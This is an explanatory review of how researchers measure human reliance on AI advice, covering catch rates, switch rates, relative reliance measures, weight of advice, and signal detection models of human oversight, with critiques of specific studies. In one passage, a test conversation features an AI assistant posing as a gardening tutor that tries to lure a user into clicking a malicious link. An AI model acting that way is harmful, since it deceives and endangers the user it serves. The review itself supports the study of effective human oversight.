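When people choose between two options and accept an AI's advice at random, their accuracy rises linearly with the share they accept, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, people who accept half of its advice will be right 50 per cent of the time. If a redesigned interface persuades them to accept 80 per cent, still at random, their accuracy rises to 77 per cent. A study that measured only accuracy would report a large improvement, even though people had become no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

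Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example in which an AI's advice is right 70 per cent of the time. Without explanations, people accept half of the advice and are right half of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60 per cent, but have very different effects on the catch rate. With the first kind, people accept only 30 per cent of the advice, all of it right, so their catch rate is 100 per cent, but they also override many right recommendations. With the second, they accept 90 per cent of the advice and override only right recommendations, so their catch rate is zero.

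In small studies, a person can also outperform the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI is right on 60 of 100 decisions and someone overrides five of its recommendations at random, that person has a 31 per cent chance of being more accurate than the AI.

To separate skill from the amount of acceptance, they propose a measure of the quality of reliance, Q, which is 0 at the lowest accuracy possible for a given acceptance rate and 1 at the highest. A accepts 95.5 per cent of the advice, so A's accuracy could have been anywhere from 90.5 to 99.5 per cent. It was 95.5 per cent, which is 5 points above the bottom of a 9-point range, so Q is 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56.

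That equals the accuracy of A's overrides. Q is the accuracy of a person's overrides whenever they accept advice more often than the AI is right. For someone who accepts advice less often than the AI is right but more often than it is wrong, Q is the catch rate. So Q measures different things in different people. It is undefined for C, whose possible range has no width.

Q depends on the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as independent of accuracy and therefore suitable for comparing studies. If a person overrides at random and accepts more often than the AI is right, their average Q will equal the AI's error rate, which is 0.33 for an AI that is right 67 per cent of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. In one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, participants had a Q of 0.29 with an AI that was right about 67 per cent of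 the time, which is slightly worse than random overriding. The same Q would be excellent for somebody reviewing the AI in the invented example.

They also use "overreliance" and "underreliance" differently from most authors. In their framework, people overrely if the share of advice they accept is larger than the share that is correct. Someone who accepts 950 of the 1,000 recommendations in the example does not overrely in this sense, even if the 950 include all 50 errors.

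The paper's final suggestion is to replace accuracy with an F-score, a standard machine-learning measure that combines two percentages, in this case the accuracy of acceptances and the share of right recommendations that the person accepts. This score barely separates A from C, at 97.6 and 97.4 per cent, because it treats accepting right advice as the goal. If the goal is instead to override wrong advice, the same formula gives 53 per cent for A and zero for C.

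### An experiment in which accuracy rose and the catch rate fell

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found in real data what the framework predicts. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI gave its verdict on each car and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on photographs and technical specifications, or both.

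| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People who saw the most information made better decisions but caught fewer of the AI's errors. Mishra and colleagues call this a blind-adherence paradox. These people accepted the AI's advice about 9 percentage points more often. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, an indiscriminate increase of that size would raise accuracy by 4.6 points, close to the actual difference of 5.1.

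The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the rise in acceptance of correct advice. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of the cases, and how often participants overrode its errors did not differ by a statistically significant amount across the four versions of the interface. When the researchers pooled the versions, however, showing the separate verdicts significantly lowered the catch rate, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. The drop came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed.

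Across the experiment, only 32 per cent of overrides were right, compared with 25 per cent expected from random overriding. Even the group with the highest accuracy would have done better, on average, by accepting everything.

In their main analysis, Mishra and colleagues call final accuracy "appropriate reliance" and conclude that explanations improve it. The paper's breakdown shows that explanations led people to accept more correct advice but did not measurably improve people's ability to catch errors. Readers should check whether other papers that report an improvement in appropriate reliance include a similar breakdown.

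### Comparing methods when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The same split matters for choosing how people and AI should work together. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two arrangements. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this second arrangement by combining existing judgements from 10 datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether an offender would be rearrested.

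| | Independent judgements with a tiebreaker, compared with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy overall | +4.45 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +10.4 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −11.9 points |

The tiebreaker method was more accurate overall in all 10 datasets, even though it let through more of the AI's errors. Each decision had two possible answers, so the share of the AI's errors that a method caught (its catch rate) was also its accuracy when the AI was wrong. The tiebreaker method was less accurate on those decisions but more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77 per cent of the time.

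Berger and colleagues' data on disagreements explain the trade-off. People who had already answered mostly kept their answer when the AI disagreed, adopting the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and rejecting it 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements in which it was right, but against it in only 47 per cent of those in which it was wrong, perhaps because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The researchers explain these results with a signal detection model.

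If the differences in the table stayed the same, the tiebreaker method would be more accurate overall with any AI that was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, its overall lead would grow to about 9 points, but its catch rate would still be 12 points lower than the other method's. A hospital that chose between the two methods by final accuracy would therefore pick the tiebreaker method, which might be the wrong choice if a few of the AI's errors were lethal.

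In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for *complementarity*, meaning that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Their AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and their participants were online workers without special expertise. The relevant analysis covers 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong.

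Some participants answered without help. Others saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In a third arrangement, the AI split the question into smaller tasks, participants answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI put together the final answer. The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
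|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% (35.5–51.4) | 19.3% (14.5–24.6) |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% (52.9–68.8) | 24.6% (19.3–30.3) |
| Smaller tasks | 35.8% (27.7–43.8) | 20.5% (15.6–25.9) |

Over all 122 questions, people who saw two suggestions were right 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for people without help and 37.7 per cent for the AI alone, which suggests slight complementarity on average. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions caused overreliance. They also report that participants adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

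The evidence for overreliance is weaker than it looks. Suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and an AI will naturally help most on questions it gets right. A significant gain alongside a non-significant one also does not prove that the two gains differ. Based on the published intervals, the difference is about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14. Participants who adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong still gave the right answer 22 per cent of the time, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes right.

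The figures also show that accuracy on the AI's errors can understate how often people catch them. Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so participants could reject a wrong suggestion and still answer incorrectly. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9 per cent of the time. A study with many possible answers should therefore report separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they then find the right answer.

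*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an extreme example of this gap. Avery and Blake are sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right. Alone, Avery gets 80 per cent of images right and Blake gets 50 per cent. They rely on the AI equally well, but with its help Avery's expected accuracy is 82 per cent and Blake's is 55 per cent.

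Separating results by whether the AI was right can still hide the errors that matter most. On questions the AI got wrong, dividing the work into smaller tasks made almost no difference on average, but it failed on all 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the question into tasks about weeds and groundcover, and none of them covered whether the tutor could be trusted.

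### Sensible acceptances that turn out wrong

All of these measures count an acceptance as a mistake if the advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object that this confuses a bad decision with bad luck. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, although the officer had the same information both times. In another example, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. It would be strange to call that deference inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong.

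Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance *outcome-graded*. They prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right, and rejects it otherwise. Other researchers extend this idea by judging reliance on its expected payoff.

The objection is correct about individual decisions, so a catch rate of 100 per cent is often an unreasonable target. But a measure that grades the person's strategy depends on what information they should have used. If C knows only that the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and would do worse alone, then accepting everything is the right strategy, even if some of the AI's failures are severe. If C's file contains evidence that a particular recommendation is wrong, C should have read it. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who leave a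 camera on automatic exposure but take over when they see snow, because they know the automatic setting handles it badly.

They also propose dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring overall performance. Luck still affects that measure, since the loan that defaults lowers accuracy too, and it is the same measure on which A and C differ by half a point.

Comparing people who reviewed the same cases is a better way to find out whether an error was avoidable. A caught nine of the ten severe failures with only 45 overrides, whereas 45 random overrides would catch about 0.5 on average. A must therefore have seen signs of trouble in those cases. Unless A had information or training that B lacked, bad luck does not explain why B accepted nine of the ten severe failures.

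## Switch rates and other measures of how advice changes a decision

Reviewer B may have accepted nine severe failures because B abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's, or B might have made the same mistakes without the AI. We could tell which only if B had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, as in a two-stage protocol.

The *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the AI's, ignores that difference.

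Two more invented reviewers, D and E, show how little we can learn from the switch rate. They work with the same AI as A, B and C, which is right on 950 of 1,000 decisions, but they answer each case alone before they see its recommendation. Each reviewer's first answer matches the AI's on 880 decisions, and 860 of these shared answers are right. In the 120 initial disagreements, the AI is right 90 times and the reviewer 30 times. D switches to the AI's answer in 60 of the 90 cases where the AI is right and in 20 of the 30 where the reviewer is right. E switches in 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 30. Neither changes a first answer that matched the AI's.

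Both reviewers have an agreement rate of 96 per cent, but it would have been 88 per cent without the advice. The *switch rate* excludes this coincidental agreement because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

Someone who ignores the AI has a switch rate of zero, however often they agree with it. D and E both have a switch rate of 80 ÷ 120, or 67 per cent, but E is much better at choosing when to switch.

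### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

The first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Researchers label these patterns in three ways, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares side by side. The last two columns count D's and E's decisions.

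| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 60 | 72 |
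| Right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 20 | 8 |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 10 | 22 |
| Right, right, wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 860 | 860 |

The traditional labels are those of the four counts. The appropriateness labels cover only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The dominance labels cover every case, but "over-reliance" has an unusual meaning in them, which is following the AI against one's own first answer, so a person who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance". Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

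### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view comes with two measures. Let N₀₁₁ be the number of decisions on which the first answer was wrong (0), the advice right (1) and the final answer right (1), and so on for the other patterns. Then

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}}\qquad\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}}$$

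Relative AI reliance is how often people accept a correction when they are wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they stick to a right answer when the AI is wrong. Some researchers combine both cases in a single figure, *accuracy after initial disagreement*, the share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 67% | 67% |
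| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 33% | 73% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 58% | 78% |

D switches in two-thirds of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, which is no better than switching at random. If someone's switching is unrelated to who is right, their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance will, on average, add up to 100 per cent. E's add up to 153 per cent. The two measures need to be read together, because people can get a perfect relative AI reliance by always switching and a perfect relative self-reliance by never switching.

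Accuracy after initial disagreement is harder to maximise, but it depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. In the example, the AI is right in three-quarters of disagreements, so someone who always switched would score 75 per cent, almost as much as E and far more than D. They would also abandon every correct initial answer when the AI was wrong.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two relative measures in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) and tested them in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). In the later paper, they argue that it matters ethically whether an AI convinced someone of a wrong answer or the person could not have solved the problem anyway. They credit one earlier study, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), with measuring overreliance in the same way, but it did not measure underreliance.

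Their experiment had 200 participants, one of whom they excluded. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their mind. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
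|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People rarely switched, which explains the high relative self-reliance more simply than Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that people could recognise wrong advice. Those who saw only the AI's verdict switched in 29.6 per cent of cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and in 28.1 per cent of cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. This is almost exactly what random switching would produce, which is unsurprising because people are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews.

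The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance (p = 0.05) without significantly lowering relative self-reliance, and the paper concludes that people did more than switch more often. This is possible but uncertain, because the gap between helpful and harmful switching grew by about 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 6 if the two measures varied independently. Casolin and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with 274 people and found no benefit for any form of reliance. Explanations that showed similar examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

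Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person with the AI is more accurate than either alone. Neither group in the experiment met this standard. A person who keeps every answer they share with the AI will beat it if they refuse its wrong advice more times than its right advice. E refuses wrong advice 22 times and right advice 18 times, and reaches a final accuracy of 95.4 per cent. D refuses wrong advice only 10 times and right advice 30 times, so D reaches 93 per cent and would do better to accept all the AI's advice.

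Studies often have too few cases to calculate these measures reliably for individuals. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. Someone who first answered both of those correctly could only have a relative self-reliance of 0, 50 or 100 per cent for the batch, and for someone who got both wrong the measure would be undefined. Group averages are more informative. In this study, people who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less than people who judged their scores accurately.

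Their questions had four possible answers, so a person and an AI could disagree and both be wrong. Such cases make the measures harder to compare, because they count towards the switch rate and accuracy after initial disagreement but not towards either relative measure.

### When the answer is a number

Estimates of prices, risks or quantities rarely match exactly, so counting switches makes little sense. Researchers instead calculate the *weight of advice*, which comes from psychological research on how people use advice from other people:

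$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose somebody values a house at £200,000, the AI says £300,000, and the person settles on £250,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. If the house then sells for £210,000, the advice made the estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.5. Somebody who reacted against the advice by lowering their estimate to £150,000 would also score 0.5, because the formula uses absolute differences. Removing the absolute value signs gives −0.5 in that case.

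An average weight can mislead too. If it is 0.5 across a group, everybody may have moved halfway to the AI's estimate, or half of them may have adopted the estimate while the others ignored it. In the second case, many people would accept any error, however large.

When a person initially disagrees with the advice on a yes-or-no decision, the weight of advice is 1 if they switch and 0 if they don't, so its average over such decisions is the switch rate. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator, the difference between the two, is zero.

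### Mistakes that the person and the AI share

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. They argue that if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes it, it is doubtful that reliance is involved at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same four patterns, also warns that nothing about reliance can be inferred from matching answers.

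That is reasonable for measuring whether the advice changed the decision, but dangerous for judging whether a person will stop the AI's errors. E has a relative self-reliance of 73 per cent, but this covers only the 30 AI errors on which E's first answer was right. E also accepted the other 20 errors, which matched E's first answers, so E's catch rate is 22 out of 50, or 44 per cent. D's catch rate is 20 per cent.

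The relationship between the two measures is

$$\text{catch rate}=k\times\text{relative self-reliance}+(1-k)\times u$$

where k is the share of the AI's errors on which the person was right at first, and u is the share of the remaining errors that the person corrects after seeing the advice. For E, k is 0.6 and u is zero. Training that teaches people to stand by their own judgement can raise relative self-reliance, but it cannot help with errors that their own judgement also produces.

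Suppose that all ten severe failures are among the 20 shared errors. E accepts them all, as reviewer C did, and still has a relative self-reliance of 73 per cent. Calculating the measure separately for severe failures would not reveal the problem either, because it includes only cases that E initially got right, and E got none of the severe ones right. This could easily happen in practice if what misleads the AI in severe cases, such as a tumour's resemblance to healthy tissue, also misleads the person.

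A two-stage study can still reveal these failures because its data include the first answers. Alongside the relative measures, researchers can report how many errors the person and the AI shared and how many of those were severe. For the nine failures reviewer B accepted, these counts would show whether the reviewer needed more scepticism about the AI or better training in the task itself.

Advice that agrees with a person's wrong answer may also do harm that a count of changed answers misses. Someone who was unsure of the answer might have checked it again if the AI's agreement had not reassured them. Their final answer is the same as their first, so only a change in confidence would show that the AI had any effect.

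### What agreement missed in medical studies

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (*Under what influence*, 2026) used confidence ratings and several other measures to study what agreement doesn't measure. They reanalysed four medical studies with, by their count, 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, heart problems on ECGs, spinal fractures on X-rays, and bowel disease in endoscopy videos. All four studies used a two-stage protocol, and the AIs were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

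| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changes to the AI's answer, as a share of all recommendations | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

Agreement was highest in the endoscopy study, but almost all of it existed before the clinicians saw any advice. The X-ray and MRI studies had nearly the same agreement, yet the AI often changed the orthopaedists' minds and hardly ever changed the radiologists'. An evaluator with only the first row could not have known how often the advice changed a decision.

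The second row resembles a switch rate, but its denominator is all recommendations instead of initial disagreements. Campagner and colleagues say that other papers call this measure the "switch fraction". Endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI in about a quarter of cases, so 7 per cent of all recommendations corresponds to a switch rate of roughly 28 per cent.

The *influence index* corrects for chance. If nearly every scan is healthy, a doctor and an AI will agree most of the time even if neither looks carefully. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha compare the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

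$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The influence index is the alpha between the final answers and the AI's, minus the alpha between the first answers and the AI's. It measures persuasion, whether that makes the answers better or worse. D and E would have nearly the same index, so the 0.27 in the X-ray study does not by itself show that the AI helped.

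The last two rows are the *dominance measures*, which are odds ratios. With N as the number of all decisions,

$$\text{automation bias}=\frac{N_{100}/(N-N_{100})}{N_{101}/(N-N_{101})}\qquad\text{self-anchoring bias}=\frac{N_{010}/(N-N_{010})}{N_{011}/(N-N_{011})}$$

An automation bias above 1 means that people switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones more often than they kept their right answers. A self-anchoring bias above 1 means that they kept wrong answers more often than they accepted the AI's corrections. Automation bias is 2.02 for D and 0.36 for E, and self-anchoring bias is 0.48 for D and 0.24 for E. The MRI radiologists, at the opposite extreme from D, almost never let the AI mislead them but also usually refused its corrections.

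These ratios use the whole sample, which is partly why Campagner and colleagues prefer them to the relative measures, but this adds little precision in practice. When N is large, automation bias is close to N₁₀₀ ÷ N₁₀₁, which contains the same information as relative self-reliance. Two small counts, 8 and 22, account for about 99 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of E's automation bias, so adding thousands of decisions on which the AI was right would not make E's score noticeably more certain. The dominance measures also count shared errors only as part of N.

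To include cases of agreement, the same paper defines a single score for appropriate reliance:

$$\text{appropriate reliance}=\frac{N_{011}+N_{101}+N_{001}+N_{000}^{\downarrow}+N_{111}^{\uparrow}}{N}$$

The arrows mean that a shared wrong answer counts only if the person's confidence fell after seeing the advice, and a shared right answer only if it rose. A further measure, *appropriate influence*, compares this score with the one expected if the person's and the AI's answers were independent and confidence were equally likely to rise or fall:

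$$\text{appropriate influence}=1-\frac{1-\text{appropriate reliance}}{1-\text{expected appropriate reliance}}$$

The measure is 1 for perfect reliance, 0 for chance and negative for reliance worse than chance. It was 0.04 for ECGs, −0.05 for endoscopy, −0.22 for X-rays and −0.59 for MRI scans, where appropriate reliance was about half of what chance would produce.

Those low scores are hard to interpret. A radiologist who is right and already certain cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so the measure counts a good decision against them. More worryingly, it counts a clinician as relying on the AI appropriately if they make the same severe mistake as the AI, become slightly less confident and go ahead anyway. The patient's outcome is the same as if the clinician had felt no doubt.

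*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) appears to pool largely the same studies, with the endoscopy data split into three, so its results are not independent confirmation. Across six settings and more than 300 medical professionals, the AI contradicted the first diagnosis in 27 per cent of cases. In those cases, clinicians switched 28 per cent of the time, from 13 per cent for MRI scans to 44 per cent for X-rays. Advice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points according to the results section, but by 2 points according to the abstract.

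The pooled score for appropriate reliance was also 0.28, which the paper classifies as "poor". The paper proposes using this score in training and regulation, but it does not yet look stable enough for either use. For what seems to be the same ECG study, with 21 participants and 20 recordings, Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17 ("insufficient" on the paper's scale) and Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 ("very good"). Campagner and colleagues describe confidence ratings for the other three studies but not for this one, so the two papers may have handled the arrows in the formula differently.

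Cabitza and colleagues conclude that clinicians refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice, and that the refusals are more consequential. Going by the biases in their summary table, clinicians accepted roughly a third of the AI's corrections and gave up roughly a fifth of their right answers when the AI was wrong, much like the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. These rates support the claim that refusals are more common, but not that they are more consequential, because the measures leave out errors that the clinician and the AI share and count every mistake as equally harmful.

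### Whether answering first changes behaviour

All of these clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that such anchoring contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their experiment.

Answering first may also have made the clinicians more careful, since requiring a first answer is a known way to reduce overreliance. He and colleagues describe how Buçinca and colleagues tested this requirement for that purpose, along with delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Most studies of appropriate reliance therefore measure overreliance under conditions that probably reduce it. Their results apply best to workplaces where people decide first, such as a clinic that uses AI for second opinions. If a hospital's software displays the AI's diagnosis as soon as the scan opens, the low automation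 bias in the medical studies is weak evidence that the hospital's doctors will catch the AI's errors.

Comparisons between interfaces may carry over better than absolute rates, but not always. For example, highlighting part of a scan could stop a doctor from looking elsewhere. In a two-stage study, the doctor has already searched the whole image, so the highlighting has less opportunity to limit the doctor's search.

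Researchers can test how much the protocol matters by randomly assigning some people to answer only once, with the advice in view. They can then compare catch rates and needless override rates between the two protocols on the same cases. If people who answer only once catch far fewer errors, the two-stage results overstate how many errors people would catch in a workplace where they see the advice from the start.

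A third group could answer without advice, to show which of the AI's errors people tend to make on their own. Schemmer and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using a statistical model to predict people's first answers from earlier unaided decisions. Neither method can establish what a particular reviewer would have answered, but either could show an organisation whether its staff and its AI are likely to miss the same severe failures, without making staff answer twice.

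## Signal detection: telling wrong advice from right advice

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may not have noticed the error, or may have had doubts and accepted it anyway. In the first case, the reviewer needs better training or better information about the case they are reviewing. In the second, they may only need encouragement to object more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone, has a separate measure for each problem. One is how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice, and the other is how much evidence of error they need before they override it.

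### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a loan officer checks an AI's recommendations, and each one arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but a right one can look odd because the applicant has an unusual job, and a wrong one can look normal. A plot of how often each level of suspicion occurs would therefore show two overlapping curves, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones.

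As long as the curves overlap, the officer will make mistakes. The theory assumes that the officer overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. Here the *signal* is an AI error, so overriding a wrong recommendation is a *hit* and overriding a right one is a *false alarm*. The hit rate H is the catch rate, and the false alarm rate F is the needless override rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

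The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Let the average suspicion be 0 for right recommendations and d' for wrong ones, and let t be the threshold. Then

$$F=\Phi(-t)\qquad H=\Phi(d'-t)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(F) = −t and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting one from the other gives discrimination:

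$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The response threshold c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to t:

$$c=t-\tfrac{1}{2}d'=-0.5\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a d' of 0. If someone's c is 0, the percentage of right advice they override equals the percentage of wrong advice they accept. Someone with a positive c needs more evidence before overriding than someone with a c of 0.

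The invented reviewers A and B both catch 50 per cent of the AI's errors and override 2.1 per cent of its right recommendations. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.021) is about −2.03, both have a d' of 2.03 and a c of 1.02. The table shows what would happen if A kept this d' but used a different threshold.

| c | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | Catch rate minus needless override rate |
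|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 147 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 62 | 0.63 |
| 1.02 (A's own) | 25 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.16 |

A manager who told A to be more suspicious could raise A's catch rate from 50 to about 85 per cent without A learning anything. The difference in the last column, which is also the corrected version of gamma for accept-or-override data, would rise too. If the theory's assumptions hold, that difference depends on both ability and willingness to override, whereas d' would stay the same.

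### Three meanings of "signal"

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well job candidates work with AI, treats the AI's errors as the signal. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so accepting it is a hit. A's hit rate is then the share of right recommendations accepted, 97.9 per cent, and A's false alarm rate is the share of wrong ones accepted, 50 per cent. d' stays at 2.03, but c changes from 1.02 to −1.02. Researchers often call a low threshold "liberal" and a high one "conservative", so the same credulous reviewer is conservative under the first convention and liberal under the second. Thresholds from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same convention.

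Older research on alarms uses a third convention, in which the signal is an event in the world, such as a faulty product. For example, in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. The researchers set the students' own d' at either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

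An inspector who uses the light sensibly needs less evidence to call an item defective when the light is red than when it is green. The gap between these two thresholds shows how much weight the inspector gives to the system, and the theory gives the best size for the gap. Students with a d' of 1 who worked with a system whose d' was 2.3 should have had a gap of 3.9 standard deviations, but their average gap was 2.0. Their final decisions had a d' of 2.0, lower than the system's, so they would have done better by following the light every time.

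But d' in this sense is calculated from the final decisions, so a reviewer who accepts all the AI's advice gets the same d' as the AI. Suppose the AI in the invented example is right on 95 per cent of the loans that would default and 95 per cent of those that would not. Reviewer C, who accepts everything, then has a d' of 3.29. Reviewer A's d' is only slightly higher, at 3.39, if A's final accuracy of 95.5 per cent is also the same for both kinds of loan. An evaluator who wants to find overreliance should therefore define the signal by whether the AI is right.

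### Oversight as a detection task

Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that signal detection theory can help researchers find out what helps them do so. On their account, overseers need enough sensitivity (d') to see an error, and their response bias (the threshold) affects whether they report it.

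Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. To apply the theory to unfairness, an evaluator first has to choose a standard of fairness. If a hiring tool recommends men more often than women, the evaluator might count this as unfair in itself, or only if the applicants were equally qualified. The same flags could give an overseer a high d' under the first standard and a low one under the second.

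Langer and colleagues divide the influences on sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that overseers need access to relevant evidence, have to notice it, and have to interpret it correctly. The evidence might be a confidence estimate or a mismatch between the AI's output and an outside benchmark. A badly designed screen can hide it, and people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. Both problems should lower d'. Interpretation depends partly on how bad overseers think the consequences of an error or an intervention would be, which should affect the threshold. Some influences probably affect both d' and the threshold. For example, a productivity target that rewards quick acceptance makes people less willing to object and gives them less time to look.

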